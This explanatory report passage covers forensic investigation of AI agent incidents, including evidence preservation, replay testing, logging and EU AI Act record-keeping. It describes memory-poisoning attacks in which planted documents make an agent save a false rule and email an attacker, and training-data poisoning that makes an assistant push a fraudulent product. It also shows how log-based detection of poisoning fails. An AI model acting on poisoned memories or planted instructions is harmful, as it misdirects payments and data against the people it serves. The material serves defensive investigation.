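Ordinary computers may hold further traces. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering chat history from a test computer even after the researchers had deleted it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) reports that the programs it examined, which run language models on a user's own machine, left prompt histories on disk as plain text. Such traces could fill a gap in the official log or contradict it. But a chat history usually contains only what the user typed and what the model replied, so it would not show which memories the software had retrieved.

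### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Forensic examiners collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived to the most lasting:

1. the model's working state in the memory of the AI chips
2. the assembled context window
3. network traffic to and from tools
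4. the agent program's state in ordinary computer memory
5. logs
6. document stores and their embeddings
7. records of the agent's actions, and its saved memories
8. the model's trained parameters, or weights
9. the training data

The context window usually disappears when the request ends, and an investigator can't recover it later unless the software logged it. For some agents, saved memories probably belong higher on the list of evidence to preserve, because a store that merges its notes every night can change much faster than a log that only grows.

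Security software can also destroy evidence when it responds to an intrusion. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) studies this problem in company networks that check every request instead of trusting anyone already inside. When such a network detects an intrusion, it may shut down the affected program, which erases the program's working memory. The researchers planted a piece of evidence in a program's memory, then started copying the memory and forced a shutdown at the same moment. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials, but it survived in all 1,000 trials where the shutdown waited for the copy to finish.

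In a second comparison, waiting added 0.14 seconds to the shutdown. Routine snapshots every one or two seconds avoided that delay and preserved long-lived evidence, but missed a short-lived item in every trial. Waiting does not help if the attacker shuts the program down.

The experiments did not involve AI agents, but the accounts department would face the same conflict. If its software stops the agent because a transfer looks suspicious, the software should save the context window first. Daily copies of the memory store would also miss a note that the agent saved in the morning and merged into another that afternoon. A log of every change, with occasional full copies as starting points, would let the investigator rebuild the store as it was at any moment.

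Losing evidence can also have legal consequences. As Srinivasan and Paramadilok summarise it, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have preserved, and the information is permanently lost as a result. The court can order measures to repair any harm to the other side, but the severe measures listed in the rule require proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The company should therefore pause merging and automatic deletion in the memory store once the supplier complains. Otherwise a background process could rewrite the supplier note that same night without anyone deciding to destroy evidence.

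### Who can reach the evidence

The conclusions an investigator can draw depend on how much of the system they can access, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model around this. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access includes the prompts, logs, document stores and tool records, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access includes only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

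In the paper's invented example, an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has white-box access and links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access and can show that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it.

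They conclude from this that the evidence that best explains an incident is often out of reach for whoever first suffers from it. A false memory is partly an exception, because the accounts department holds the text containing the wrong account number. The department's prompts, memory store and logs therefore matter more than the model's weights. But the supplier knows only that no money arrived, and it has to request everything else from a company that may owe it the payment.

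The process model is a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

### Running the payment again

If the company kept the exact prompt, the investigator can give it to the model again. The answer may differ, because models usually generate text partly at random. Settings, software versions and the state of the tools can also change the result.

A single replay proves little, because if the model chooses the new account 70% of the time, about 30% of replays will fail to reproduce the payment. An investigator would learn more by running the prompt 200 times with the supplier note and 200 times without it. If the agent chose the new account in 140 runs with the note and in none without it, that would be good evidence that the note made the difference.

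The comparison matters because a model does not always follow what the search returns. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, ran 360 trials in which the search always returned a poisoned record, typically as the top result. The agent emailed the attacker in 141 trials, including all 60 about following up a meeting, but in none of the 60 about compliance reports. A log showing that the supplier note ranked first would not establish that the note caused the payment.

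Replay also requires the same model. A provider may update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation, and tests on its successor show only how the successor behaves. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, for example, responded very differently to the same information about sources.

Recording the model's name may not be enough, because a provider can change the model behind a name. In Leong's tests, the false alarm rate for one model on one task differed by a factor of about 44 between two collection dates. The difference came from a change in how often the agent completed its ordinary tasks, but Leong could not trace it further because neither set of records identified the model that had actually answered.

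Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped record that others can verify, linking an output to the exact model version, settings, retrieved material and serving software that produced it. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can partly achieve this by keeping the model file and its hash, but one that rents access to a model depends on the provider.

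### Looking for poisoning in the logs

An investigator may not know which memory to suspect. Leong first proposed detecting memory poisoning from the order of an agent's actions, without reading any memories or messages. In the attack, a planted document gets the agent to save a false rule that certain emails must also go to an outside address. In a later session, the agent searches its stored facts. The search lists only their names, so the agent has to open the rule to get the address, and it then emails the attacker.

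The first version of the paper described this sequence, opening a stored fact and then sending an email, as a "behavioral invariant". A rule that flagged any session containing the sequence caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of 601 other sessions. A classifier trained on 19 features of the logs did slightly better.

However, in all 601 other sessions the agent had been poisoned and the attack then failed, so none was ordinary work. Leong later preregistered a follow-up, fixing its hypotheses and methods in advance, which had not been done for the original classifier. The follow-up covered 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The classifier flagged 24.7% of them when looking up memories was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged every session in which a lookup came before an email, and no others. The later version of the paper reports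 that the classifier has failed as a standalone tool.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks make up 1% of sessions, then even at the lower false alarm rate and with 98% of attacks caught, it is

(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) ≈ 3.9%

or about 25 false alarms for every real attack. Leong then tried flagging emails to outside addresses, but this flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in another test. Requiring both signs still flagged 58 of them. An accounts agent would do no better, since looking up a supplier's account and then paying it is its normal job.

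The classifier's early result was strong because the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of the 19 features. A table listing the most common label for each combination performed as well as the classifier.

### When a log can show that a memory was read

Part of the original finding held up. If an agent can reach the false rule only through a logged lookup, a successful attack has to leave that lookup in the log. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks of this kind, but no single test covered enough distinct scenarios to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

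In many agents, however, the software searches the memory store and inserts the results into the prompt, so the log of the model's tool calls contains no lookup. In the trials where the search always returned the poisoned record, none of the 141 successful attacks involved a logged lookup of it. A detector that reads only tool calls can't recover this missing step, however much it is improved.

Even when a lookup is logged, it may not be the source of the information the agent acted on. In another test, 12 of 40 successful attacks included a lookup of a harmless fact before the email, but the attacker's address had reached the model by another route. An investigator who saw only the sequence of actions could blame the wrong memory.

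The accounts department should therefore log the identifier and hash of every memory that enters the prompt, whether the model retrieved it or the software inserted it. The log would show which memories the model received, though not which ones influenced the payment.

### What a qualified person could certify

Srinivasan and Paramadilok describe which US rules of evidence their system's records could help satisfy. Hashes, signatures and handling records can help authenticate a log. Records that software routinely makes as events happen may also qualify for the business records exception to the hearsay rule, if the circumstances are trustworthy. But hashes and signatures do not by themselves make a log admissible, and they do not show that its entries are true.

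Certificates under Rules 902(13) and 902(14) can replace a witness on authentication, but not on everything else the company wants to prove. For the accounts agent, the division might look like this:

| Statement | How the company could support it |
|---|---|
| The exported log matches the log on the server | A certificate comparing hashes |
| The software automatically records every prompt, memory search and tool call | A certificate from someone who knows how the logging works |
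| Neither the model nor the accounts staff can edit the log | A certificate describing who has access, ideally with hashes that an outsider kept |
| The prompt of 24 March contained the new account number | The certified log |
| The supplier note caused the agent to choose that account | An expert who has run replays |
| Somebody planted the web page to deceive the agent | An expert and other evidence, such as the website's access records |
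| The account did not belong to the supplier | The supplier or the bank |

The person who signs the certificate should word it narrowly. An engineer can test the claim that "the log accurately records the text sent to the model," but can't vouch for one as broad as "the system produces accurate supplier records." The certificate should also state what the log leaves out, such as memories the software inserts automatically, and any period when logging failed.

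One certificate may not be enough if the company rents its memory store from one firm and its model from another. Its own engineer may not know how either firm makes its logs, in which case the company would need certificates from people at those firms. It would be wise to agree on this when signing the contracts.

Courts test expert evidence separately for reliability and may consider a method's error rate. An expert who used Leong's sequence of actions to identify poisoning would have to explain why the same method flags a quarter to more than half of harmless sessions. Offering a language model's conclusion from the logs without an expert would raise the problem that draft Rule 707 is meant to address.

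### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

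Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I

The accounts agent would probably fall outside both groups. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives examples of the listed uses that include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and paying suppliers is not similar to any of these. An agent that remembered details about job applicants and used them to rank candidates would be much more likely to qualify.

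Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 refers to events and does not mention the contents of memory. Saving or retrieving a note is plausibly an event, so a log might have to record that it happened. But an entry such as "memory 4127 retrieved at 09:32" might satisfy the article without preserving the note's text. aai-institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. An investigator could argue that an entry without the text fails the article's stated aim of making the system traceable.

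Technical standards may eventually settle the question. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and that the rest are still in development. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures arise from how they divide tasks and oversee each other.

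The six-month minimum is also too short for long-term memory. An agent could save a false note in March and first act on it in November, after the provider had lawfully deleted the log showing where the note came from. To prevent this, a company would have to keep a record of each memory's origin for at least as long as the agent can retrieve that memory or anything written from it.
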